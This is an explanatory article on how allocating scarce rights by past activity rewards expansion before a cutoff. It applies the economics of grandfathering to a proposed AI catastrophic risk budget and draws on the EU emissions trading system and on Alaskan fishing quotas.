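# Racing to build up activity before an AI risk allocation takes effect

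## How allocating by past activity rewards expansion before the cutoff

Governments that ration something scarce often give each user a share in proportion to past use. Regulators have divided fish catches and pollution permits this way. A user who expects such a rule can secure a larger share by fishing or emitting more in the years that will count. The same problem could arise with proposals to limit the total risk of catastrophe that AI developers may create, because someone would have to divide that total among them. If governments divided it by past activity, developers would have a reason to expand their AI work before the limit took effect.

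### Why a limit on total risk needs dividing

A catastrophic risk budget is a ceiling on the total probability of catastrophe that AI developers together may impose over a period. The budget metaphor appears in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which starts from society's risk tolerance, the total risk it will accept from AI systems. Once someone has quantified that tolerance, developers may "spend" risk up to it as they build models. The framework's precedent is aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft makers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. Under the framework, a developer divides its budget among capabilities, giving more to coding, for example, if coding is its priority. Dividing one total among competing developers is harder.

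A limit on total risk does not determine how much risk each developer may take. Suppose society accepted a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, and three developers each took that as permission to run a 40 percent chance. If the three risks were independent, the combined chance would be 78 percent. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledged the general point that overall catastrophic risk depends on what multiple developers do, not just one.

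There is also little reason to expect developers to hold back on their own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize while a catastrophe at any one of them destroys every lab's stake. Each lab keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction a common rule would bring.

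A risk allowance is the part of the budget that one developer or state may use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The example assumes that there are three frontier companies and that regulation could cut the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent. The resulting allowance is roughly 1 percent of risk per company per month.

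*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how to convert such monthly figures into a total probability. The monthly rate of catastrophe, called the hazard, adds up across months and companies, and a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). One company at 1 percent a month for a year accumulates 0.12, or a probability of about 11 percent. Three companies at 1 percent a month for 18 months accumulate 0.54, or about 42 percent. (The AI Futures Project's example allows 18 months, at full speed, between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything.) A longer period would need a lower monthly cap to stay within the same total.

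In that example, every company has the same cap. A regulator could instead use a history-based AI risk allocation, which gives larger allowances to developers with more past AI activity.

### Grandfathering and three responses to it

Grandfathering means allocating rights in proportion to past activity. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, trace the word to the American South of the late 1800s, where legislators exempted people from literacy tests and poll taxes if their grandfathers had voted. Almost all markets in natural resources now allocate rights by historical harvest, partly because it is politically easy to give the largest rights to those who have already invested most.

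*Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) uses the word in a second, related sense, for rules that exempt whatever someone produced before a set date or hold it to a looser standard. An old power plant that is exempt from a new pollution limit, for example, doesn't receive a share of an allocation.

The baseline period is the months or years whose recorded activity determines later shares, and the cutoff date is the last day on which activity counts towards a share or an exemption. For example, if a regulator divides allowances in 2030 according to the computing power each developer used in 2027 and 2028, the baseline period is those two years and the cutoff date is the end of 2028.

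An anticipation effect is any change in behaviour that comes from expecting a rule not yet in force. Three kinds are easy to confuse.

A baseline race is expansion during the baseline period to receive a larger share later. Costello and Grainger illustrate it with a thought experiment about groundwater. Farmers who expect tradable pumping rights in proportion to past pumping have a reason to pump more than is profitable today, since each extra unit enlarges their future allocation. They add that California had at that point passed new groundwater rules but not yet implemented them.

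Front-loading means doing something earlier to avoid a coming cost or ban, when there is no share of an allocation to gain. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) studies it in freight trucks. When new emission standards are about to change the price of new vehicles, buyers may purchase earlier to avoid the cost of compliance.

Holding back is the least visible of the three. A company that expects to sell carbon offsets, which are credits for cutting emissions below a baseline, earns more credits if its baseline is higher. It may therefore delay a switch to renewable energy that it would otherwise have made. Its emissions need not rise, so an observer would notice only by knowing about the cut it didn't make. A company that makes the cut anyway may get a smaller share as a result, which is the early-action penalty.

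People may increase an activity before a rule takes effect even when doing so won't earn them a larger allocation, so front-loading alone is not evidence of a baseline race. Costello and Grainger cite research by McDermott and colleagues in which fishing pressure more than doubled in an area after the announcement that it would become a marine reserve. The coming closure is enough to explain the increase, because boats were taking fish while they still could. Gun sales similarly jump ahead of gun control laws. These cases show that people act on expected rules, but not whether they would give up profit today for a larger share tomorrow.

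Two comparisons help separate the baseline race from front-loading. If a regulator announced that it would auction every right, developers would have no reason to race for a larger baseline, but front-loading would continue because the cost or ban would still be coming. When the cutoff date falls well before the rule starts, developers racing for a share have no reason to continue after the cutoff, while those trying to escape a ban still have a strong reason to continue until it begins. AI developers also already race for commercial leadership, so fast growth before an expected rule would need to be compared with the growth that competition alone would have produced.

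### The model of Costello and Grainger

Costello and Grainger put the incentive into a model with two periods. In period 0 nobody regulates the firm, and it chooses a level of activity e, which might be tonnes of emissions or litres of water. Its profit π(e) rises to a single peak and then falls. In period 1 a market in rights begins with probability ω; with probability 1 − ω nothing changes. If the market does begin, the firm receives a free allocation

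A = F + θe.

F is a fixed amount that the firm gets whatever its history, and θ is the amount that each unit of period-0 activity adds. Both are sums of money, namely the value of the rights at the later market price. The formula covers most of the usual ways of handing out rights:

| Rule | F | θ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grandfathering | zero | positive |
| Equal shares | positive | zero |
| Part equal, part grandfathered | positive | positive |
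| Full auction | zero | zero |

A negative θ, under which past activity shrinks the allocation, gives what Costello and Grainger call reverse grandfathering.

Money in period 1 counts for less than money now, by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. In period 0 the firm therefore chooses e to maximise

π(e) + δω(F + θe),

plus its expected period-1 profits, which do not depend on e from the firm's point of view. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

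π′(e) = −δωθ.

If the firm expects no rule, the right-hand side is zero, and the firm expands until one more unit would add nothing to profit. Grandfathering makes it expand further, until the loss on the last unit today equals the discounted, probability-weighted value of the rights that unit will bring. F does not appear in this condition, so a generous free allocation does not cause a race if it is the same for every firm. The incentive to race depends on how steeply the allocation rises with past activity.

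If θ is positive, the firm's period-0 activity is larger than it would be with no regulation and no expected market, and it increases with θ (Proposition 1 of the paper). The proof relies only on the shape of the profit curve. Since π′ falls as e rises, a more negative π′ means a higher e.

Suppose π′(e) = 10 − e, so that the firm would choose e = 10 if it expected no rule, and suppose δ = 0.9, ω = 0.5 and θ = 4. Then δωθ = 1.8, the condition becomes 10 − e = −1.8, and activity rises from 10 to 11.8. The firm's profit in period 0 falls from 50 to 48.38, a loss of 1.62, but it expects extra rights with a present value of 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24. Its expected net gain is therefore 1.62, not counting the harm from the additional activity.

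The firm does this even though the rule has no more than a 50% chance of taking effect. With a 10% chance (ω = 0.1), it would still expand to 10.36, and if it were certain of the rule, it would expand to 13.6. Doubt therefore reduces the expansion but doesn't eliminate it. Even before a formal announcement, the firm will expand if it thinks a market may come and that past activity will count. In legal scholarship, Nash's *Allocation and Uncertainty* similarly argues that people who expect grandfathered rights may behave inefficiently to secure more of them. It adds that legal uncertainty makes it harder for them to adjust, and that governments may respond by counting only activity from before the restrictions.

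Proposition 1 establishes the direction of the effect, assuming that a firm maximises profit and believes the allocation rule will be applied. The size of the effect depends on how quickly profit falls beyond the peak, and a firm already using all its chips or boats may have little room to expand. Costello and Grainger also simulate the effect for fishing on the high seas and find large losses.

### When everyone draws on a fixed pot

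In the model above, each unit of past activity earns the firm a fixed sum, whatever other firms do. That assumption is reasonable if the regulator can buy back surplus rights, as New Zealand did after giving fishermen too many. It fits a catastrophic risk budget less well. Such a budget is meant to cap total risk, so a larger allowance for one developer means smaller allowances for the others.

Suppose four developers each have an activity level of 10, and a regulator will divide a budget of 100 units among them in proportion to their activity in the baseline period. If none of them raises its activity, each gets 25 units. If only one raises its activity to 15, it accounts for 15 of a total of 45 and gets 33.3 units. If all four raise their activity to 15, each still gets 25 units, but total activity is 60 instead of 40.

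| Developers that move to 15 | Allowance for one that moves | Allowance for one that stays at 10 | Total activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 25 | 40 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 45 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 18.2 | 55 |
| 4 | 25 | – | 60 |

A developer gains by moving if the extra allowance is worth more than the profit it gives up. Suppose each developer has the profit curve from the earlier example, so that going from 10 to 15 costs 12.5 in lost profit, and suppose a unit of allowance has an expected present value of 4. A developer that moves alone gains 8.3 units worth about 33, well above the cost. If its three rivals have all moved, following them raises its allowance from 18.2 to 25, which is worth about 27. Moving is the better choice in every row of the table. But if all four move, their allowances are the same as if none had, and each is 12.5 worse off.

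This is a prisoner's dilemma. If a developer that would rather be cautious stays at 10 while others expand, its allowance falls from 25 to 18.2. Even a developer that does not want a larger share therefore has a reason to expand in order to keep the share it has.

The race eventually stops because an extra unit of activity earns a smaller share of the allowance as total activity grows. With all four at 15, one more unit of activity would earn about 1.25 units of allowance, worth 5, but would reduce profit by 5, so none of them expands further. A more valuable allowance raises this stopping point. So does a flatter profit curve, because expansion then reduces profit by less.

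Activity in this example is a plain number, which is roughly adequate for fish or carbon. For AI, the extra 20 units could themselves be dangerous. If the allocation is based on past frontier development, the developers would be creating additional catastrophic risk in the one period the budget does not cover.

### Why Coase's claim does not reach back before the rule

Economists have often treated the initial allocation of rights as affecting the distribution of wealth but not efficiency. This view goes back to a 1960 paper by Ronald Coase. If trading costs nothing, rights end up with whoever values them most, regardless of who held them first.

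Costello and Grainger accept this for the period after the market opens, and their model shows why. Suppose rights trade at a price of 3 and a firm again has π′(e) = 10 − e. The firm will choose an activity level of 7, where one more unit would earn exactly what the right costs. It will do so whether it starts with 9 rights and sells 2 or starts with 5 and buys 2, because by then its allocation is a lump sum that it can't change. Fowlie and Perloff's study of the nitrogen oxide permit market around Los Angeles gives this part of the theory some empirical support.

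Before the cutoff, the allocation is not yet a lump sum, because the firm is still creating the history from which the regulator will calculate its share. The choice between grandfathering and equal shares therefore changes what the firm does during this period. Coase's argument takes the starting allocation as given, but in the baseline period the firm can still influence it. Costello and Grainger do not present this as a refutation of Coase. Their result is consistent with his view if transaction costs include the time and friction of setting up a market, and he thought such costs were nearly everywhere.

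Later trading cannot undo the damage either. When harm depends on a stock, such as the fish left in the sea or the carbon already in the air, a race before the market opens makes the starting stock worse. Frontier AI may be similar. Gan separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which accrues every month the model is there. Capability that developers gained in a baseline race would still exist after the cutoff date. Unless safety research had kept up, the monthly hazard at the start of the budget would be higher than without the race.

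Coase's claim also holds only if rights can be traded, and a regulator might well forbid developers to sell risk allowances. Developers would still race under such a ban, because they would value an allowance for the development it permits. θ would then measure that value instead of a market price.

### When anticipation can raise welfare

Sartzetakis, Laplante and Xepapadeas (1997), in *Strategic Behaviour of Polluters During the Transition from Standard-Setting to Permits Trading*, found conditions under which more activity before a rule takes effect benefits society. They consider two firms already subject to a limit on emissions per unit of output. The firms expect the regulator to switch to tradable permits and split a fixed number between them according to their emissions in a base period.

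As in a baseline race, each firm wants higher recorded emissions. But the existing standard is binding and firms in the model cannot break it, so they can emit more only by producing more. Two firms that compete by choosing quantities (a Cournot duopoly) produce less than would be best for society and charge more than the last unit costs to make. Competing for permits raises output and lowers prices. Consumers gain more than the firms lose, and society is better off if the extra pollution does less harm than that difference.

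The result depends on all of these features. Without market power, output would not be too low. Without a binding emissions standard per unit of output, firms could raise emissions by spending less on cleaning up, which would not benefit consumers. The firms also have to be fairly similar. When permits are a fixed fraction of base-period emissions, both firms raise output by the same amount, so the less efficient one gains market share and industry costs go up. The damage from additional pollution also has to be low. Sartzetakis, Laplante and Xepapadeas call the welfare effect ambiguous in general.

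They also point out that free permits favor established firms over newcomers less than it appears, because firms competing for the permits give up part of their value in advance by selling output they would not otherwise have sold at those prices. In their model, this can use up most or all of the advantage. In the example of the four developers, each gave up only 12.5 in profit for an allowance worth 100.

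The disagreement with Costello and Grainger is about what was wrong before anyone expected a rule. In the 2022 model, unregulated firms already do too much of something harmful, so any further expansion makes matters worse, while in the 1997 model they also make too little of something useful. Frontier AI has few developers, so the assumption of market power is plausible, and serving more customers with existing models might lower prices with little added danger. The assumption of low damage is much harder to defend if the activity that counts is training more capable models. The 1997 result would also require an existing, binding limit on danger per unit of activity. Without one, a developer could build up its record by working faster and less carefully.

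## European emission allowances and the firms that cut emissions early

The EU Emissions Trading System is a natural place to look for a baseline race. Power stations and factories must hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit in a year, and they can buy extra allowances or sell spare ones. Governments gave away nearly all the first allowances, mostly in proportion to past emissions, and companies knew for more than three years that a scheme of this kind might be coming. *The Ten-Year Rule* (Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues, 2005) valued a year's allowances at about €38 billion, at a price of just over €20 each.

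### The base years that governments chose

The European Commission first suggested emissions trading in March 2000 and proposed a law in October 2001. The EU adopted the law in October 2003. Trading began on 1 January 2005, and the first phase ran to the end of 2007. Member states had to give away at least 95 percent of the first-phase allowances, but each could decide how to divide them. They set out their decisions in national allocation plans, due on 31 March 2004 (1 May for the countries then joining the EU). The Commission ruled on the last plan on 20 June 2005, nearly six months after trading started.

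Costello and Grainger cite this period as a possible case of the baseline race. They write that states allocated permits according to emissions in 2001–2004, after the trading scheme was announced and before it started, and that this may have led firms to emit more. They present this as an anecdote, and the national plans don't support the dates. In *Designing National Allocation Plans for EU emissions trading*, Betz, Eichhammer and Schleich (2004) compared 16 plans, some of them drafts, and found that grandfathering usually relied on years between 1997 and 2003. A plan due in March 2004 could not have included a full year of 2004 emissions.

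Germany had the most plants in the scheme. In the Federal Ministry for the Environment's *National Allocation Plan for the Federal Republic of Germany 2005-2007* (2004), the base years depended on when a plant opened:

| Plant opened | Emissions that determined its allowances |
| --- | --- |
| Before 2000 | 2000, 2001 and 2002 |
| In 2000 | 2001, 2002 and 2003 |
| In 2001 | 2001 (scaled up to a full year), 2002 and 2003 |
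| In 2002 | 2002 (scaled up to a full year) and 2003 |
| In 2003 or 2004 | The operator's forecast, corrected later for actual output |

In *The Allocation of European Union Allowances*, Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman (2006) studied ten member states and found that the UK, Sweden and Denmark had good enough records to use baselines reaching back to 1998. Latvia's draft plan used years as early as 1997 or even 1993.

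Costello and Grainger are therefore wrong about 2004, and wrong to suggest that Europe had a single baseline. But part of their concern is justified. Emissions in 2002 counted in Germany, and the Commission's proposal was public by then. The German government did not settle on 2000–2002 until 28 May 2003, so owners of older plants could not have responded to the decision itself, though an owner who guessed it in advance could have responded during 2002. For plants that opened from 2000 on, emissions in 2003 also counted, and part of that year was still to come when the government decided.

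Firms would have had trouble guessing the base year, though. Germany first argued for 1990, which would have matched the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. It dropped the idea because nobody could reconstruct what individual plants had emitted in 1990. A company that expected 1990 to count had nothing to gain from emitting more in 2002.

The German formula shows how much a company that guessed correctly could have gained. A plant received allowances equal to its average yearly emissions in the base years, times the three years of the phase, times a compliance factor of 0.9755 that scaled claims down to fit the national total. One extra tonne in 2002 raised the three-year average by a third of a tonne, so it brought 0.98 of an allowance over the phase. At €20 an allowance, a power station could have lost up to about €20 per tonne emitted on extra electricity and still gained overall.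 This estimate doesn't discount for delay or doubt, and in 2004 Betz and colleagues still expected rather low allowance prices. With a six-year baseline, the same tonne would have brought only half as much.

### How the early-action penalty works

The formula that gives a firm more allowances for each extra tonne it emits in the baseline period also gives it fewer for each tonne it saves. Suppose two plants each emit 100 tonnes a year. One cuts to 80 before the baseline period, and the other makes the same cut after it. The government gives each plant allowances for 90 percent of its baseline emissions.

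| | Plant that cuts early | Plant that cuts late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline emissions | 80 | 100 |
| Free allowances per year | 72 | 90 |
| Emissions after both have cut | 80 | 80 |
| Result | Buys 8 | Sells 10 |

At €20 an allowance, the early plant pays €160 a year and the late plant earns €200. The early plant is therefore €360 a year worse off, even though the two are now equally clean and it cut its emissions sooner.

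European officials knew about the problem. The German ministry acknowledged in its plan that, other things being equal, grandfathering gives more allowances to inefficient plants than to those that had already modernised. Phylipsen, Gardiner and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Harmonisation of Allocation Methodologies*, a report for the Commission, that grandfathering "can reward inaction". The problem was especially awkward for Denmark, where allocating by recent emissions would have penalised power stations for cuts they had made under an existing national carbon trading scheme. Denmark instead gave its electricity producers allowances at a common rate per unit of output.

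### What it cost to reward early action

The simplest remedy was to start the baseline earlier, and Phylipsen and colleagues found that it was also the most common in the first phase. Suppose the early plant in the example made its cut at the start of 2000. With a 2000–2002 baseline, it gets 72 allowances a year. With a 1998–2003 baseline, its emissions average 86.7 tonnes (two years at 100 and four at 80), so it gets 78. A plant that made the same cut in 1997 still gets 72, because a baseline doesn't credit cuts made before it starts. Old records are also often missing.

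Germany also offered a special credit that gave a qualifying plant allowances for its full baseline emissions, with no compliance factor, for 12 years after its modernisation. The owner had to show that emissions per unit of output had fallen by a set percentage, which rose from 8 percent for work completed in 1996 to 14 percent for work completed in 2002. Cuts did not count if they came from lower production or closing equipment, if the law required them, or if public money had largely paid for them. Plants newly built in those years qualified without any evidence. Shortly after adopting the plan, the cabinet moved the first eligible year from 1996 back to 1994.

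The credit offset little of the penalty for cutting early. With the German factor of 0.9755, a plant with baseline emissions of 100 received 97.6 allowances a year, and one that had already cut to 80 received 78.0. The credit raised the second figure to 80, closing a tenth of the gap. The government exempted the early cutter from the further reduction it asked of everyone else, but still based the plant's allocation on its lower emissions.

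In practice, the credit was worth somewhat more. *Emissionshandel in Zahlen*, a 2005 leaflet from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, describes an additional proportional cut that the authorities made because claims exceeded the national budget. The ministry later put the total reduction for energy plants at up to 7.4 percent. If the credit protected a plant from all of that reduction, it closed about a third of the gap.

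Because the national total was fixed, credits for early action left fewer allowances for other companies. The ministry calculated that the credits lowered those companies' compliance factor by 0.0047, or about half a percent of their baseline emissions. It first expected plants emitting 100 million tonnes a year to qualify, then 114 million after the cabinet widened the window. The final figure was 111 million, more than a fifth of the emissions in the German scheme.

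Much of this may not have been climate policy. Betz and colleagues name the power company Vattenfall as one of the main beneficiaries, because it had invested heavily in East German power stations. Much of East German industry was being rebuilt after reunification anyway. The UK and Finland concluded that they could not reward early action objectively at individual plants. A credit that a government announced in 2004 for work completed by 2002 could compensate a company, but it could have motivated the work only if the company had expected it.

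The problem was smaller in the US Acid Rain Program, the sulphur dioxide allowance market that Congress created in 1990. The program based allocations on a power station's past fuel use and a common emission rate, so a station that had cleaned up early could receive as much as a dirtier one that burned the same amount of fuel. Congress also reserved 300,000 bonus allowances for utilities that saved energy or used renewable power before the limits applied to them. A utility earned one allowance for every 500 megawatt-hours it saved or generated this way, whether the electricity replaced came from a dirty coal plant or a clean gas plant. Congress took the reserve out of other utilities' later allocations.

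In 1998, after the Kyoto conference, US senators John Chafee, Connie Mack and Joseph Lieberman proposed a bill that would have let the president promise credits to companies that cut emissions voluntarily. The companies could have used the credits if the country later adopted binding limits. Unlike credit granted after the fact, such a promise can change behaviour. But the credits would have come out of a limited national total, leaving less for companies without them. Opponents also objected that companies holding credits would gain a financial interest in the treaty's ratification. Congress never passed the bill.

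### Updating and the ten-year rule

Even a perfectly chosen baseline solves the problem for only one phase if governments use more recent emissions to recalculate shares for the next. This recalculation, called updating, starts a new baseline period while the scheme is running.

Suppose a government sets a plant's yearly allowances for 2008–2012 at 90 percent of its average emissions in 2005–2007. One extra tonne in 2006 raises that average by a third of a tonne, which brings the plant 0.3 of an allowance in each of the five later years, or 1.5 in total. The plant has to hand in only one allowance for the tonne, so it gains from emitting it if the owner is certain of the rule and doesn't discount the future much. If the owner thinks the rule has a 50 percent chance and discounts the later allowances by a fifth, the expected return is 0.6 of an allowance. The tonne then has a net cost of 0.4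 of an allowance, so a carbon price of €20 has the effect of a price of €8.

Betz and colleagues warned in 2004 that companies might fear that their 2005–2007 emissions would determine their later shares, and so choose to buy allowances instead of cutting their own emissions. The Commission indicated that second-phase allocations should depend on what companies had done before 2005. Germany's second plan nevertheless moved the baseline forward to 2000–2005, which included the first year of trading, according to the Federal Ministry for the Environment's *Germany tightens up its national climate protection programme* (2006).

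Keeping the first baseline forever would avoid the problem, but Åhman and colleagues thought this would be hard to defend. They calculated that if a scheme cuts emissions by 5 percent and the cost of each further cut rises steadily, the allowances are worth 38 times what the cuts cost. Giving them to the same companies indefinitely would transfer wealth on the scale of the land that North American railroads received in the 19th century. Companies would also still be receiving free allowances decades later for what they emitted around 2000.

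*The Ten-Year Rule* proposes that governments update the baseline with a lag of ten years, so that emissions in 2005 would affect allowances in 2015. Resources for the Future's summary of the paper adds that a plant that shut down would keep its allowances for ten years, so its owner would not run obsolete equipment just to keep them. Under Germany's first plan, by contrast, a closed plant received no allowances from the following year onward unless its owner transferred them to a replacement.

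Åhman and colleagues expect the lag to affect current behaviour "slightly or not at all". That seems optimistic if delay alone weakens the incentive. An allowance due in ten years is worth 61 percent of its price today at a discount rate of 5 percent, and 39 percent at a rate of 10 percent. The incentive gets close to zero only if companies also doubt that the scheme, the rule or the plant will still exist in ten years. They had good reason to doubt this in 2005, when European carbon trading was a few months old. The rule would give less protection in a scheme that companies expected to last. Åhman and colleagues also suggest a second ten-year rule, a gradual move to auctions, which would end the link to past emissions.

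### Cement plants that produced more to keep their allowances

The clearest evidence that European companies changed their output for the sake of free allowances comes from the third phase, which began in 2013. The EU still based allocations on historical production, but it wanted to stop giving full allocations to plants that were barely running. (Germany had tried something similar in the first phase by reducing allowances for plants whose emissions fell below 60 percent of baseline.) The new rule had steps, called activity-level thresholds:

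| A plant's output, relative to its historical level | Share of its free allowances the next year |
| --- | --- |
| 50 percent or more | 100 percent |
| 25 to 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 to 25 percent | 25 percent |
| Below 10 percent | None |

*EU ETS, free allocations and activity level thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2014) examined how this affected 246 plants that make clinker, which manufacturers grind into cement. Clinker production causes most of the industry's emissions. Demand for cement had fallen by half or more in several countries since 2007, so many plants were near a threshold.

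They give the example of a plant with a historical output of 1 million tonnes of clinker that would normally have produced 400,000 tonnes in 2012. At an allowance price of €9, its full allocation is worth €6.5 million. If it produces only 400,000 tonnes, it loses half its allocation. If it makes another 100,000 tonnes, it keeps the full allocation but needs about €0.72 million in allowances for the extra emissions. The plant therefore comes out ahead if making and disposing of the unwanted clinker costs less than €2.53 million.

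This is so attractive because the allocation rises in a step. The last 100,000 tonnes of clinker save allowances worth €32.50 per tonne. If the allocation rose evenly with output, each tonne would bring allowances worth only €6.50.

To measure the effect, Branger and colleagues had to estimate what each plant would have produced in 2012 without the thresholds. They couldn't use the previous year's output, because EU cement consumption fell by 13 percent between 2011 and 2012, so they built the estimate from historical data and statistical modelling. They then compared the actual outcome with three alternatives: the same thresholds without strategic behaviour, historical allocation without thresholds, and allocation based on each year's output.

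They estimate that the thresholds led companies to produce 5.8 million extra tonnes of clinker in 2012, or 4 percent of EU output. This added 5.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, over 5 percent of the industry's emissions. The response was especially strong in Spain and Greece, where demand was low. Companies moved production from busy plants to those below a threshold, exported more, and used more clinker in their cement in place of cheaper materials. The thresholds did reduce surplus allowances by 6.6 million compared with having none. Basing allocation on current output would have removed a further 39.5 million.

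The figures depend heavily on the estimate of what would have happened otherwise, as Branger and colleagues acknowledge. But in interviews for an earlier study, cement executives consistently confirmed that where local demand was too weak to reach the thresholds, they raised output to reach them.

This gaming took place inside a running scheme, so it is weaker evidence about a race before a scheme begins. The companies knew the exact thresholds, could see how far each plant was from the next one, and would receive the allowances within a year. European companies in 2002 had none of these advantages. The study shows that firms will produce more than they otherwise would to protect an allocation, even when they have to pay for the additional emissions, but not that they would have raised output by 4 percent, or at all, for an uncertain reward several years later.

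### Did firms emit more before 2005?

There is no direct evidence that they did. Costello and Grainger say only that the allocation rule may have had this effect. The records needed to settle the question are also poor. *The Impact of the European Union Emissions Trading Scheme on Regulated Firms* (Martin, Muûls and Wagner, 2016) notes that plant-level emissions from before 2005 were not readily available. Governments collected the figures for their national plans in a hurry, with little verification.

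This let companies overstate their emissions, which was cheaper than increasing them. A plant that emitted 100 tonnes but reported 110 would get the same larger allocation as one that had emitted 110, without buying extra fuel. It is not clear how common this was. Buchner and colleagues found that figures submitted for the plans could differ by as much as 20 percent from earlier data, but they thought that companies had generally cooperated in good faith. False reporting would have loosened the later limits, but it would not have added carbon to the air before 2005.

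Once trading began, it became clear that governments had given out too many allowances. The European Commission (2006) reported that emissions in 2005 were just over 2 billion tonnes, compared with an average yearly allocation of close to 2.2 billion. A baseline race could have produced this surplus, but so could other causes. Suppose a plant receives 110 allowances and emits 100 tonnes. It may have pushed its emissions up to 110 tonnes in the base years and then returned to normal. It may have exaggerated its past emissions, or its government may have allowed for growth that never came. Or it may have emitted 110 tonnes for ordinary reasons and then made a real cut.

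Generous forecasts explain at least part of the surplus. Most governments estimated what industries would need in 2005–2007 and set their totals accordingly. Buchner and colleagues found that Poland, the Czech Republic, Sweden, Spain and Denmark allocated between 3 and 13 percent more than recent emissions. The UK allocated 10 percent less, and its plants were short of allowances in 2005. Real cuts also explain some of the surplus. Martin and colleagues review one estimate that these cuts came to 100 to 200 million tonnes over 2005 and 2006 together. The estimate starts from the figures in the national plans, so if companies had exaggerated their past emissions, some of the apparent cuts never happened.

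In *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009) tried to separate these effects by modelling what each country would have emitted without the scheme. They found surplus allowances, real cuts and what they call emissions inflation. The inflation finding covers 2005–2007, when the scheme was already running, so it isn't evidence of a baseline race. At most it would support the worry about updating.

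A rise in emissions during the base years would not be enough to show racing either. Danish emissions rose 18 percent just before the scheme began, from 30.9 million tonnes in 2002 to 36.6 million in 2003. Buchner and colleagues attribute such swings to rainfall, because Denmark burns more coal and exports the electricity when Norway and Sweden have less water for hydropower. In Germany, the environment ministry complained in 2006 that industry had emitted 13.5 million tonnes a year more in 2003 and 2004 than in the other years from 2000 to 2005. Companies could have been building up a record for the second phase, but the ministry offered no evidence of this, and economic growth or weather could have had the same effect. Any racing would have backfired for energy companies, since the ministry cited the increase as one reason for planning to cut their second-phase allowances by 29 percent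 instead of 15.

A better test would compare plants that expected to join the scheme with similar plants that did not, using records that companies had no reason to exaggerate. Martin and colleagues describe studies in Germany and France that used official energy-use data to measure the scheme's effects after it started. The same kind of data could show whether the two groups had already diverged in 2002 or 2003. This would also matter for the later results, because if the plants in the scheme had raised their emissions to get more allowances, a return to normal after 2005 would look like a success for carbon trading.

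## Fishing quotas based on catch history

We can't tell from the European records whether companies raised their emissions to earn allowances. *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program* (Pautzke and Oliver, 1997) reports that boats were entering Alaskan fisheries to build up a record of catches, and explains why fishery managers had been unable to stop them. Pautzke and Oliver headed the staff of the North Pacific Fishery Management Council, which recommends fishing rules for federal waters off Alaska.

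### How a catch record becomes a quota

An individual fishing quota is the right to land a set percentage of a fishery's total allowable catch, which managers set each year. Managers usually base the initial shares on catch history, meaning the recorded landings for each boat or owner during a set of qualifying years. An owner who landed 1 percent of the fish in those years gets roughly 1 percent of the allowable catch from then on.

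Fishermen therefore gain twice from a fish landed in a qualifying year, first by selling it and then by receiving quota for it. Prices from Alaska's halibut and sablefish fisheries give a rough idea of the quota's value. Managers there averaged landings over five years, so one extra pound in a qualifying year brought about a fifth of a pound of quota every year afterwards. Pautzke and Oliver report that permanent quota later sold for as much as $9 a pound, while the fish itself might fetch $1.50. At that top price, a fifth of a pound of quota was worth $1.80, more than the pound of fish that earned it.

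Nobody fishing in 1988 could have known that price, but suppose an owner had guessed it, put the chance of quotas at one in three, and halved their value because they were years away. Each extra pound of recorded catch would still have been worth 30 cents, so the owner would have done better landing fish at a loss of 20 cents a pound than staying in port. An owner thinking of retiring would have had the same reason to keep the boat working for another season or two.

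When managers already limit the total catch, extra boats make the fleet reach that limit sooner, and managers close the season earlier. The race doesn't necessarily kill more fish, but owners spend more on boats and fuel to divide the same catch, much like the four developers competing for a fixed budget.

### Halibut and sablefish off Alaska

The Alaskan programme began in 1995. Only people who had owned or leased a vessel that landed fish in 1988, 1989 or 1990 could receive quota. The amount depended on their catch in their best five years between 1984 and 1990 for halibut, or between 1985 and 1990 for sablefish. Someone who had landed 10,000 pounds in each of five years could expect about 10,000 pounds of quota a year, while someone who had landed that much in 1990 alone could expect about 2,000.

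Sablefish owners knew before the 1988 season that rights might be coming, though not which years would count. In September 1987 the council had announced that it would develop either licence limits or transferable quotas for the sablefish longline fishery, in which boats set long lines of baited hooks. In December 1988 it declared open access unacceptable, and in autumn 1989 it took both options to public hearings. It added halibut to the plan only in 1990, the last qualifying year, but it had been discussing limits on entry to that fishery since 1978. It chose quotas for both fisheries in December 1991.

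The number of vessel owners landing sablefish rose from 244 in 1985 to 706 in 1988, and the number landing halibut rose from 2,479 in 1985 to 3,883 in 1990. The sablefish season in the eastern Gulf of Alaska shrank from 180 days in 1984 to 20 days in 1990. By then the halibut fishery opened only three or four times a year, for a day or two each time, even though the stock was in good shape. Crews fished on those days regardless of the weather.

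Pautzke and Oliver give building up a catch record as one cause. They write that once an industry learns that managers may close a fishery, "effort pours in to establish a fishing history". In 1983, the US Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, had similarly written that speculators had entered the halibut fishery because the council had been considering limits.

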